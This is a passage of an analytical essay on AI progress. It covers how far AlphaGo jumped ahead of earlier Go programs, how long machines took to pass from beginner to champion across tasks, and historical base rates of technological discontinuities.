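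When a simulation reached the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averaged two scores for the position, one from the value network and one from playing the game to the end, as earlier programs did, with a small, fast policy choosing the moves. After running its simulations, AlphaGo played the move they had visited most often.

### From Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero

In October 2015 AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion and a professional 2 dan. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. Fan Hui won two of their five informal games, which allowed less time per move. AlphaGo had therefore reached professional level, but Fan Hui was far from the strongest player in the world.

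In March 2016 a stronger version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. In January 2017 another version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. In May AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, by three games to none.

DeepMind's last Go program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the network started with only the rules and played at random. The program played itself, using tree search to choose moves. The researchers then trained the network to predict both the moves the search had chosen and the winner, which made the next round of searching stronger. After three days of training, the program won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million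 practice games, a larger network won 89 out of 100 games against AlphaGo Master. *AlphaGo Zero*, by Silver and Hassabis (2017), identifies Master as the version that beat Ke Jie.

Go programs took at least 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. The last part of that progress, from the first win over a professional to clear superiority over the best players, took under two years.

Go programs that are far stronger than professionals in ordinary games can still be beaten. In 2023 a strong amateur won more than 90% of a series of games against a version of KataGo, an open-source superhuman program, by using a tactic built around large circular groups of stones. Researchers had found the weakness by training another program to look for one, and later attempts to remove it with further training only partly succeeded.

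### How large the jump was

A win rate can be converted into a difference in strength with the Elo system, which gives each player a rating. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the expected share of games won is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Turned round, the formula gives the rating difference from the results:

*D* = 400 × log₁₀(*E* / (1 − *E*)).

AlphaGo Zero won 89 games against Master and lost 11, which implies an Elo gap of 400 × log₁₀(89/11), or about 363 points. This gap also supports Grace's choice of 2017 as the year programs became superhuman. Master's three wins over Ke Jie could have been luck, but even if Ke Jie had been 363 points stronger than Master, AlphaGo Zero would have been his equal.

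Before the match with Fan Hui became public, DeepMind tested AlphaGo on a single machine against five other programs, including Crazy Stone and Zen. It won 494 of 495 games, or 99.8%. Under the Elo formula, that record implies a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(494), or about 1,080 points.

That figure is imprecise. One more loss would have lowered it to about 960, and with no losses it would have been infinite. Some of the opponents were also much weaker than others, so wins against them are weak evidence of AlphaGo's lead over the best one. Silver and colleagues used all the games together to give each program its own rating. They rated AlphaGo at 2,890 and Crazy Stone, the strongest of the others, at 1,929, a lead of 961 points.

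The lead has to be converted to stones to compare it with the earlier rate of progress. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur rank with about 230 points. At one stone per rank, 1,080 points is 4.7 stones and 961 is 4.2. Their handicap games give a similar result. AlphaGo won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone after giving it four stones, worth three free moves under the rules of that test. A 77% win rate corresponds to another 210 points, or about one stone, for a total lead of roughly four stones.

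At the long-run rate of one stone a year, AlphaGo was between four and five years early. The jump looks somewhat larger when measured by the programs' own ranks. Crazy Stone ranked four dan above Pachi but was only 631 points ahead, or about 160 points per rank. By that conversion, AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone was six stones. Neither estimate reaches the ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity.

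Later versions of AlphaGo widened the lead. The table below uses ratings from both DeepMind papers, counting 230 points as one stone and one stone as a year of progress. It measures each program's lead over Crazy Stone in October 2015 and subtracts the time that had passed since then.

| Program | Date | Rating | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, one machine | October 2015 | 2,890 | 961 | 4 |
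| AlphaGo, many machines (beat Fan Hui) | October 2015 | 3,144 | 1,215 | 5 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | March 2016 | 3,739 | 1,810 | 7 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 2,929 | 11 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 3,256 | 12 |

The AlphaGo programs would barely qualify as a moderate discontinuity if counted as a single development. DeepMind made the gain in several large steps over two years, so no single version accounts for all of it.

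The figures in the last two rows are probably too high. DeepMind rated its later programs largely through games against one another, and nobody has checked how many stones Master could give a top professional. A stone also seems to be worth more than 230 points among the strongest players. Lee Sedol's rating was around 3,500, nearly 1,600 points above Crazy Stone. At 230 points per stone, that gap would be almost seven stones, yet Crazy Stone had already beaten top professionals with a four-stone handicap. If a stone is worth more at that level, the later versions were fewer stones ahead and fewer years early than the table shows.

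The size of AlphaGo's jump depends even more on whether the slow years before it are taken as the trend. In 2012 a program needed about four stones to beat a top professional. At one stone a year, programs would have caught up in 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so measured from 2012, AlphaGo's arrival at the top human level was not a jump. But programs had gained perhaps one stone against professionals in the three years before AlphaGo, and if that rate is the trend, a four-stone lead equals about 12 years of progress.

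The same match results can therefore imply anything from no discontinuity to a moderate one, depending on the trend. But the choice of trend makes little difference to whether AlphaGo was a large discontinuity, because even the slow rate would have to be nearly ten times slower for a four-stone lead to equal a century of progress.

### What experts had forecast

Many people thought AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui came much earlier than expected. Google's researchers wrote in *AlphaGo* (2016), the company's announcement of the result, that experts had expected to wait at least another ten years for a program that could beat an elite professional. Silver and colleagues made the same claim in their paper and cited three works for it. Two date from 2000 and 2002, when "at least ten years" was a good forecast. The third is a 2014 magazine article in which a journalist asked Coulom when a machine would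 win without a handicap. He guessed ten years and added that he did not like making predictions. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui less than two years later.

Coulom knew as much about computer Go as anyone, so his surprise is some evidence of a large jump. But other specialists had expected faster progress. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had been Deep Blue's chief engineer, predicted in *Cracking Go* (2007) that a machine could match the world champion at Go within ten years. He thought the same kind of intensive search that Deep Blue used would eventually work in Go. He was right about the date but not the method, since AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

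The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage collected more examples the day before the match with Lee Sedol began. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), he reports asking Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved one form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. Alex Champandard, a specialist in AI for games, recalled a meeting about a year before AlphaGo at which experts generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

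Hiroshi Yamashita made the most accurate forecast. In 2011 he extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted that they would overtake the best humans in four years, which was about one year off. Brundage points out that progress slowed after 2011, so Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated the exercise in 2015. But Brundage doubts that any such extrapolation would have put the date ten years away.

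Nobody had systematically surveyed Go experts before AlphaGo, so there is no typical forecast to compare it with. The popular claim that AlphaGo came ten years early relies mostly on Coulom's guess.

### How much was hardware

AlphaGo also had far more computing power than its rivals. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), which run neural networks quickly. In DeepMind's tests, Crazy Stone used 32 CPUs and no GPUs. Brundage argues that comparing the two programs directly mixes the effect of better methods with the effect of more hardware.

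Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, so we can partly separate the effect of hardware from that of software. All but the last two versions below ran on one machine with 48 CPUs.

| GPUs | CPUs | Rating | Lead over Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 | 252 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 | 809 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 | 921 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 | 961 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 | 1,211 |
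| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 | 1,239 |

Brundage bases his case on the version of AlphaGo that ran on one GPU, which was 252 points stronger than Crazy Stone. That lead is about one stone, or one year of ordinary progress, so on this comparison the jump is a quarter as large.

The next row of the table greatly weakens that conclusion. A second GPU raised AlphaGo's rating by 557 points, more than all the other hardware increases in the table combined. With two GPUs it already had 84% of the lead it had with eight. The one-GPU version was probably so weak because both neural networks had to share the same chip. That setup was badly balanced, so its rating is a poor measure of how good DeepMind's methods were on modest hardware.

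The large cluster added less to AlphaGo's strength than you might expect from its size. Going from 8 GPUs to 176 added 250 points, or about one stone. This helped against professionals, but AlphaGo was already about four stones ahead of other programs with only 8 GPUs.

Other programs with plenty of hardware were much weaker than AlphaGo. The largest version of Facebook's Go program, Darkforest, used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as AlphaGo on one machine. It reached 5 dan on KGS, one rank below Crazy Stone. It had a policy network and tree search but apparently nothing like AlphaGo's value network.

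DeepMind also measured what each part of AlphaGo contributed on the same machine. With tree search and fast simulated games but neither neural network, its rating was 1,457, well below Crazy Stone's. Adding the policy network raised it to 2,416, and adding the value network as well raised it to 2,890, so the two networks together added about 1,400 points. The networks would have been too slow to use without GPUs, and the GPUs would have been of little use without the networks, so it makes little sense to divide the improvement between hardware and software.

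The computers used during play contributed even less to the gains of 2017. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero each ran on a single machine with 4 of Google's specialised AI chips, while the version that beat Lee Sedol used 48. Silver and colleagues found that a newer network design improved AlphaGo by more than 600 points, and that merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

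A small team could have run the finished AlphaGo Zero program but could hardly have afforded to train it. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had grown about tenfold a year since 2012, mainly because researchers learned to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. AlphaGo Zero was at the top of that trend.

### Rivals, team size and effort

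Other Go programs had improved by the time DeepMind announced its result, so Crazy Stone was not quite the right comparison. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen, reportedly using neural networks, briefly reached 7 dan on KGS, one rank above the older programs. Darkforest had gained two or three ranks within a few months. If Zen is the baseline, AlphaGo's lead on one machine with eight GPUs falls from about four stones to three, and with two GPUs the lead is a little under three.

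Other Go programs kept improving. According to results listed by computer-go.info, in July 2016 Zen received a two-stone handicap and beat Cho Hye-yeon, a professional 9 dan. It also gave two stones to each of two 6 dan amateurs and beat them both. These results show that a small team with a good description of AlphaGo was still well behind it nine months after the match with Fan Hui. Because DeepMind had published its methods by then, the results don't show how quickly others would have caught up unaided.

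DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, including experienced Go programmers, while Facebook had one or two working on Darkforest. Brundage argues that forecasters should track what small teams can do with small computers separately from what a large company can do with a large budget. AlphaGo was the first project in the large-budget category, so nobody can say whether it was above or below the trend for projects of that size.

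This explains much of the jump, but the jump still counts as a discontinuity because AI Impacts defines one by results, regardless of spending. A Go player in 2014 also had no way of knowing that Google would take an interest. The explanation matters more for the analogy with AGI. Go programs could improve suddenly in part because so few people had been working on them. A problem that already attracts most of an industry's money and researchers has less room for this kind of jump.

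When AlphaGo is limited to two GPUs and compared with the stronger rival programs, its lead shrinks to about two and a half stones, or two to three years of progress at the earlier rate. Brundage reached a similar view by a different method, suggesting that the victory came perhaps a few years ahead of schedule. The size of DeepMind's team could explain some or all of this remaining lead.

Brundage also considered what would have happened if DeepMind had started at another time. The same methods would probably have failed ten or twenty years earlier for lack of computing power. With the much better hardware of ten or twenty years later, the first working version might have gone from amateur to superhuman level in one leap. This is the closest the history of Go comes to supporting the slow-start argument, since a long wait could have produced a bigger jump. But the size of that jump would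 have depended on how long a workable method went untried while computers improved. The decades before 2006 in which Go had been hard added nothing to the jump. Researchers had trained neural networks to imitate expert Go players as early as 2008, and DeepMind had a program at professional level seven years later.

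## How long machines took to pass from beginner to champion in other tasks

Go programs took 30 or more years to progress from beginner to superhuman level, which fits poorly with the slow-start argument's picture of a machine that is useless for years and then suddenly better than everyone. AI Impacts measured how long machines took to make the same progress in five other tasks, mostly in short studies it published in October 2020.

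The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human minds sit close together on the scale of possible intelligence, with the "village idiot" just below Einstein. If so, a machine that took decades to reach the bottom of the human range might cross it very quickly. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* replies that people differ enormously at particular tasks. In one year of the Putnam mathematics competition, for example, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

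| Task | First attempt to beginner | Beginner to top level | What counted as top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | 49 years (1957–2006) | A program rated above every human |
| English draughts | 4 to 10 years | 33 to 38 years (to 1994) | Six draws with the world champion |
| StarCraft | about 0 years | about 21 years (1998–2018) | A 5–0 win over a strong professional |
| ImageNet image labelling | over 14 years | 3 years (2012–2015) | Fewer errors than one practised person |
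| Diabetic retinopathy | began near expert level | 10 or 20 years (to 2016) | Level with eight eye doctors |

In all three games, programs played like human beginners within a few years of being able to play at all. They then spent a long time better than some people and worse than others. Only image labelling looks much like the slow-start pattern, in which machines stay below human level for a long time and then pass through the human range quickly.

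### Chess and draughts

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that machines took about 49 years, from 1957 to 2006, to go from beginner to superhuman play. The starting date comes from a graph by Hans Moravec that shows a program at about 800 Elo, a typical beginner's rating, in 1957. Moravec gave no source for the figure, and another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1,000 by about 1950. In 2006, the program Rybka reached 2,902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, a higher rating than any human has had.

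Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov is better known, but AI Impacts doesn't use it as the endpoint because a player can win one match without being stronger overall. Using 1997 would shorten the time from beginner to champion to 40 years. The date based on Rybka's rating is also inexact, since the Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by their games against one another, and such ratings are only roughly comparable with human ones.

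These figures imply that the best program gained about 43 points a year across the human range. The top rating rose by another 656 points from 2006 to July 2020, or about 47 a year, so the pace changed little after programs overtook the best human. By 2020, the rating gap implied that the best program would score about 98% against the strongest human on record.

The dates for draughts are less certain, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) calls its own data somewhat unreliable. Arthur Samuel of IBM showed his program on television in 1956, when it could probably beat novices. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion, although he first won that title four years later. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Tinsley then withdrew because he had cancer, and Chinook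 took the title. The draws suggest that Chinook was about as good as Tinsley rather than superhuman.

A crossing time shows how long programs took to get from beginner to champion, but not how their progress was spread over that time. All the progress in a 30-year crossing could have come in the final year, and AI Impacts has no evidence on whether draughts programs improved steadily between the two levels.

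AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) compared the best computer chess rating on the Swedish list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 with a straight-line trend. It found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the trend's rate. The most notable jump, of four years in 2008, is probably the same one that AI Impacts elsewhere dates to 2007 and puts at just over five years.

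Part of the 2008 jump came from the association moving some programs to a much faster computer at about the time a new version of Rybka took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 points. Two other rating lists also showed a large jump around then without a change in hardware, so the new Rybka was a real advance too.

AI Impacts copied the ratings in this series from Wikipedia without checking them. The series also leaves out Deep Blue, because it covers only programs on standard computers and IBM built Deep Blue with its own chess chips. It is still the best evidence on any of these tasks, and it covers the whole period in which programs overtook the world champion.

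### StarCraft, image labelling and eye disease

StarCraft is a war game in which players command armies in real time and can't see most of what the opponent is doing. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) measures from 1998, the year the game came out. The game's built-in opponent doesn't count, because it can see what a human player can't. Korzekwa got the impression from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs that a program without this advantage could have beaten a new player from the start.

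The end point is December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a strong professional but not a champion, who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. People also disagreed about how much AlphaStar won because it could give commands faster than a human can. The 21 years are a rough guide at best, because AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a later game than the one used for the starting point.

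ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its annual contest, a program gets five guesses at what each picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimated beginner performance by testing five people, some of them friends of the staff, because hardly anyone labels ImageNet pictures as a hobby. The five had no time limit and got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. A neural network called AlexNet passed that median in 2012, getting about 85% right.

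For the top of the range, AI Impacts used one person who had studied the categories and then mislabelled 5.1% of 1,500 pictures. In 2015 a network reached an error rate of 4.5%, but with a sample of 1,500, chance alone could produce a difference of that size. The bigger problem is that the range is narrow. It runs from a casual visitor to somebody with some practice, while the chess range runs from a beginner to the best player in history. This probably explains part of the gap between 3 years for labelling pictures and 49 for chess.

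AlexNet set off the wave of neural-network research that led to AlphaGo, but AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found no ten-year discontinuity. The best error rate had fallen from 28% in 2010 to a little over 25% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 16%. Measured against a straight line, that is three years ahead of trend. But cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, so AI Impacts also tried the logarithm of the error rate, which gives four years, and its reciprocal, which gives six. Two earlier contests are too few to show which curve is right.

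Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the back of the eye. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson (2018) defined expert level as the average performance of 14 eye doctors, who caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy patients. The first program Johnson found, from 1996, caught 88% of cases but cleared only 84% of healthy patients, so it missed fewer cases than the doctors but raised about three times as many false alarms. In 2016, a Google system caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%, which Johnson counts as slightly better than the experts. Johnson estimates that AI took about ten years to cross the human range, although the 1996 program and the Google system are 20 years apart.

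Even 2016 may be too early. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a later test of seven programs on the same 311,604 images from American veterans. The programs caught between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders. Programs that began close to expert level took decades to get slightly past it, and some have not done so outside the laboratory.

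### Why a steady climb can look sudden

Suppose a chess program gains exactly 43 Elo points every year and the world champion never improves. The table below shows how the program would do against the champion, according to the Elo formula. The last column is its chance of winning a six-game match outright, ignoring drawn games.

| Time | Rating gap | Expected share of games | Chance of winning the match |
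|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years before drawing level | −860 | 0.7% | almost none |
| 10 years before | −430 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 5 years before | −215 | 22% | 3% |
| Drawing level | 0 | 50% | 34% |
| 5 years after | +215 | 78% | 87% |
| 10 years after | +430 | 92% | 99% |

The program improves by the same amount every year, but nearly all the change in its match results happens within about a decade. Someone who follows only its matches against champions sees it lose badly for decades and then become unbeatable. Because these matches are rare, the change may seem to happen between one match and the next.

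Slate Star Codex points out that Go programs took twenty years to get from losing to children who played with a heavy handicap to beating Lee Sedol, but only six months to get from no wins against a professional to beating him. Both figures are correct, but only people who followed the handicap games saw the earlier progress. AlphaGo came a few years early, though the six-month figure greatly exaggerates the jump.

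### Tasks that machines mastered between 2023 and 2026

None of the AI Impacts studies covers the large language models that have since overtaken people at many tasks. These models seem to go from beginner to champion much faster than the systems in those studies, and the clearest record of this comes from programming contests.

For *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI entered several of its models in simulated contests from Codeforces, a website that rates programmers on an Elo-like scale. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, rated 808, ahead of 11% of competitors. The reasoning models o1-preview and o1 reached the 62nd and 89th percentiles, and by February 2025 an early version of o3 had reached 2,724, ahead of 99.8%. OpenAI's models went from near the bottom to near the top in nine months. The jump was smaller for machines in general, because Google DeepMind's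 specialised AlphaCode 2 had already reached the 85th percentile in 2023 by writing up to a million candidate programs for each problem.

AI systems made the same climb in live competition at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. An OpenAI system finished in the 49th percentile in 2024. In 2025 its successor beat all but five of 330 contestants (The Decoder, *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, 2026). In 2026 a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535 out of 600 under the contestants' time and submission limits (Ginsburg, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026), while the best human scored 498.

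OpenAI's models were not good enough to enter the algorithm division of the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). A year later, an OpenAI system solved all five problems in that division, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. An OpenAI researcher told viewers that the system could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

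Scores are an imperfect measure of how machines compare with people. *ALE-Bench* (2025) found that the rating of OpenAI's o4-mini-high placed it in the top 11.8% of human programmers, but its average performance placed it only in the top 22.3%, because a few excellent results had raised its rating. The comparison also depends on how much computation the machine uses. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored below the average contestant on two of several IOI problems, but it had only one attempt at each, while contestants could submit up to 50 times.

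Models seem to have overtaken experts about as quickly outside programming as within it. In late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the best model scored 39%. Models passed the experts within roughly a year. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that models answered open-ended biology questions about 40% worse than specialists in 2022, overtook them in 2024 and were 60% better in 2025. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviewed results of this kind and concluded that models have repeatedly gone from well below experts to matching or beating them in one to two years.

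That figure can't be compared directly with the 49 years for chess, because it covers only the last part of the range. The last part was sometimes quick in older cases too. IBM's Watson took two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* to beating the best player in 2011, and AI Impacts guesses that the whole human range would have taken at least a decade. A fairer figure for programming is about five years, from around 2021, when language models could write short scripts, to the contests of 2026, which is still far less than any of the board games took.

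The recent sample is also biased towards tasks that machines took little time to master. If researchers wrote a test in 2023 and models had beaten it by 2026, the models cannot have taken more than three years. Slower tasks are missing because machines have not yet mastered them, so the total time is unknown. Household chores are one example. Margondai and colleagues cite a success rate of only 12% for robots doing real chores in 2026.

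Even with that allowance, the time from beginner to champion has almost certainly become shorter for work that a computer can do and check. Programming systems still passed through the middle of the human range, so they did not jump straight from useless to superhuman. But an observer who checked only once a year, at the IOI, would have seen machines perform like an average contestant in 2024, like a gold medallist in 2025 and better than every contestant in 2026.

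## How often technologies jump: surveys of historical trends

People remember calculators, Go and chess because a machine ended up beating everyone, so these cases can't show how common jumps are among technologies in general. That requires a base rate, which is how often jumps occur across a whole class of technologies. AI Impacts and Nuño Sempere each tried to estimate one by counting jumps. Academic researchers, most of whom had no interest in AI, have studied the related question of how well a technology's past progress predicts its later progress.

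### How AI Impacts searched for jumps

AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped. It asked people on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for abrupt graphs, and offered rewards for strong examples. Discover magazine reported that the rewards ranged from $50 to $500. At the end of 2019, AI Impacts still hadn't finished investigating about fifty suggestions.

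The researchers then had to choose what to measure. A better cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, might change how much cotton a worker can clean in a day, what it costs to clean a dollar's worth, or how many workers get hurt. They preferred metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data. They avoided metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

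A researcher calculated the past rate of progress at each new data point by judging where the current trend had begun and averaging the progress from there to the previous point. This average depends only on the first and last figures, so an error in either can change the size of a discontinuity. The researchers ignored any point with fewer than two earlier ones, and any point that looked impressive only because earlier records were probably missing.

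They ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

| | Over 10 years | At least 100 years | Robust | Robust and at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

The 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, because one event can show up in several trends. Ten events produced the 14 in the last column. The earliest is the Pyramid of Djoser, from about 2650 BC, which counts three times because AI Impacts measured the height of structures in several ways. The latest is a superconductor from 1987. Four of the ten involve getting something across the Atlantic faster. Grace expects many details are wrong, but would be surprised if corrections changed the list of ten by more than three events.

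Large robust discontinuities were more common than Grace had expected, but most progress happened without them. On average, they accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend, and only 1.4% of new data points were discontinuities of this kind.

Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in a technology is a reason to expect more fast progress soon afterwards, much as happened with electronic computers after ENIAC.

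Some of the 88 discontinuities probably reflect trends that were hard to fit. In ten cases the researchers switched between treating the trend as a straight line and as an exponential, and all ten contained a discontinuity, compared with only about half of the 20 trends with a consistent shape. Trends that change shape might be more prone to jumps, but extrapolating with the wrong curve also produces apparent jumps that a better curve would remove. The "robust" label is meant to filter these out, and it removes about three quarters of the 88.

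### Why a third is an upper bound

AI Impacts found large robust jumps in 12 of 38 trends (32%), but this is not a reliable estimate of how often technologies in general have such jumps, because AI Impacts asked people for suspected jumps and then looked for metrics likely to show them. If only 5% of all trends contained a large robust jump, and people were ten times as likely to suggest a trend with one as a trend without one, about a third of the suggested trends would contain a jump, which is close to what AI Impacts found.

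AI Impacts therefore treats its figure as a loose upper bound. It is loose partly because the researchers may also have missed some jumps. They examined some trends for only a limited period, and the records for others were too poor to show whether a jump had occurred. For example, the price of books in England fell steeply after the invention of the printing press, but it had also fallen steeply not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment. With so little earlier history for comparison, AI Impacts could not call the later fall a clear break from the trend.

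The share with a large robust discontinuity also depends on whether we count trends or areas. The 12 trends that had one belong to nine of the 21 areas, so the share is 32% by trend and 43% by area. An area with several metrics has several chances to contain a jump, so adding more metrics could raise the share by area further.

Both percentages cover the whole recorded history of a trend, which often spans centuries. AI Impacts found an average of one large robust discontinuity per trend per thousand years. Even if AI were typical of these trends, the chance of such a jump in any given decade would be about 1%.

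### Features, performance and AI

Results differ a lot between kinds of metric, which the averages don't show. AI Impacts sorted its trends by whether they concerned products people use or basic technical quantities, and by how close the metric was to the purpose of the work.

| Type of metric | Trends | Discontinuities over 10 years | Trends with a large discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature, such as ship size | 16 | 73 | 11 |
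| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Product performance proxy, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All other types | 8 | 5 | 1 |

Product features account for 73 of the 88 discontinuities. None of the six product performance proxies had a large one. A plausible reason is that anyone with enough money can build an enormous ship, whether or not it is needed, but it is harder to make a sudden large gain in something many people are already trying to improve.

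Performance proxies are a fairer test of the slow-start argument than features are, and chess ratings, which show no ten-year discontinuity, fit the pattern. The amount of useful work an AI system can do would also be a performance proxy. Its number of parameters, the adjustable values in its neural network, is a feature, more like the tonnage of a ship. Scores on AI tests fall in between, because developers can improve a system's scores more than they improve its usefulness.

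Six trends is a very small sample, though. If performance proxies were as prone to large jumps as product features, the chance of finding none in six would be about one in a thousand, so luck is a poor explanation for the gap between the two. But if 30% of performance proxies had a large jump, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding none in six. Both calculations treat the trends as independent, but they aren't, since four of the 38 are different ways of measuring tall structures.

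The zero also depends on two decisions that AI Impacts could have made differently. It measured improvements in cotton cleaned per worker per day in 1747 and 1788, each equal to more than a thousand years of progress at the previous rate, but left them out of the count because it suspected that records of earlier gins were missing. It also must have classed the speed of a short message across the Atlantic as a feature, since that trend had three jumps of over a thousand years and would otherwise have counted. Yet speed was surely the main purpose of a telegraph, and reclassifying that trend would make the result one in seven.

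Grace adds that features may be easier to measure, so researchers choose them more often and find more jumps in them. The table is decent evidence that jumps in features poorly predict jumps in performance, but much weaker evidence that performance rarely jumps.

### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

In 2020, Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by using a list that hadn't been compiled with jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's articles on the history of technology and judged, mostly from the article on each, whether it had a discontinuity. He thought that 19 did, 13 might have and 18 probably didn't.

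He rated 12 of the 32 actual or possible discontinuities as big: those in aviation, nuclear technology, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. The 18 technologies without a discontinuity included ceramics, film, condoms, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines, which are physically impossible.

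Sempere's 12 out of 50 is 24%. To get a figure comparable with AI Impacts' large robust discontinuities, he assumed that about a third of the 12 would qualify if somebody measured them properly. That leaves 4 out of 50, or 8%, which he rounds to about 10%.

He also estimated how long such jumps take to arrive. Counting from the first mention of each technology, the average wait for a big discontinuity was 1,055 years, but the very long prehistories of printing, aluminium and flight raise that average. He then left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the start of the technology if that was later. The remaining 11 waits range from 13 to 163 years and average 88, which implies roughly a 1% chance of a jump per year. This rate applies only to the 10% of technologies that do jump, so the chance for a technology about which nothing else is known is about 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts'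 average.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Sempere used AI Impacts' 32% to reduce his count from 12 technologies to 4. He also judged the 12 cases by impression, without measuring anything. He says that someone interested in discontinuities will probably see too many, and suggests pooling several people's judgements.

One of the 12, the transistor, looks doubtful. Sempere suggested that it may have jumped with the MOSFET, the type that made modern computer chips possible. But early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the transistors they eventually replaced, and Nordhaus's data show hardly any change in the pace of computing around 1959, when engineers invented the MOSFET. Sempere's method still has an advantage over AI Impacts' because it can count jumps, such as printing, that lack good figures.

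For AI, Sempere raised his estimate of the probability that it is the kind of technology that jumps from about 10% to about 30%. If it is, he put the chance of a jump at perhaps 2% a year. Together these estimates imply a probability of around 5% to 6% in any decade. He said he had not derived the adjustment in a principled way. One reason he gave for it was that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have been a discontinuity.

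GPT-3 is a weak reason for tripling the estimate. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest language model of a few months earlier, but parameter count measures a model's size rather than its performance. GPT-3 seems to have been close to the existing trend in how well it predicted text, which is the more relevant measure.

Applying the label "large and robust" to AI at all is a bigger problem. On the fastest-moving AI metrics, even ten years of progress is an enormous factor, and no system could produce a century's worth at once. The 30% makes sense only as the probability of a jump that would feel like the historical examples, and Sempere gives no threshold for that.

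His figures also cover jumps at any time in a technology's history. AI could have one while programs are still far below human level, or in a narrow task such as translation. A large jump when AI reaches or passes human level must be less likely than one at some point in its history, unless there is a special reason to expect it then.

### Two replies to Sempere

Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the AI Impacts investigation, replied that the two projects had measured different steps of the same process. AI Impacts' 32% is the share of promising candidates that had a large robust jump. Sempere had estimated how many technologies would become promising candidates, so it made sense to multiply the two figures.

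Korzekwa could also check the borrowed 32% figure against eight technologies on Sempere's list that AI Impacts had investigated. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausibly having big discontinuities, and AI Impacts had found large robust ones in three of those seven, or 43%. Using 43% would raise the estimate for Sempere's list from 4 technologies to about 5, but seven cases are too few to distinguish 43% from 32%.

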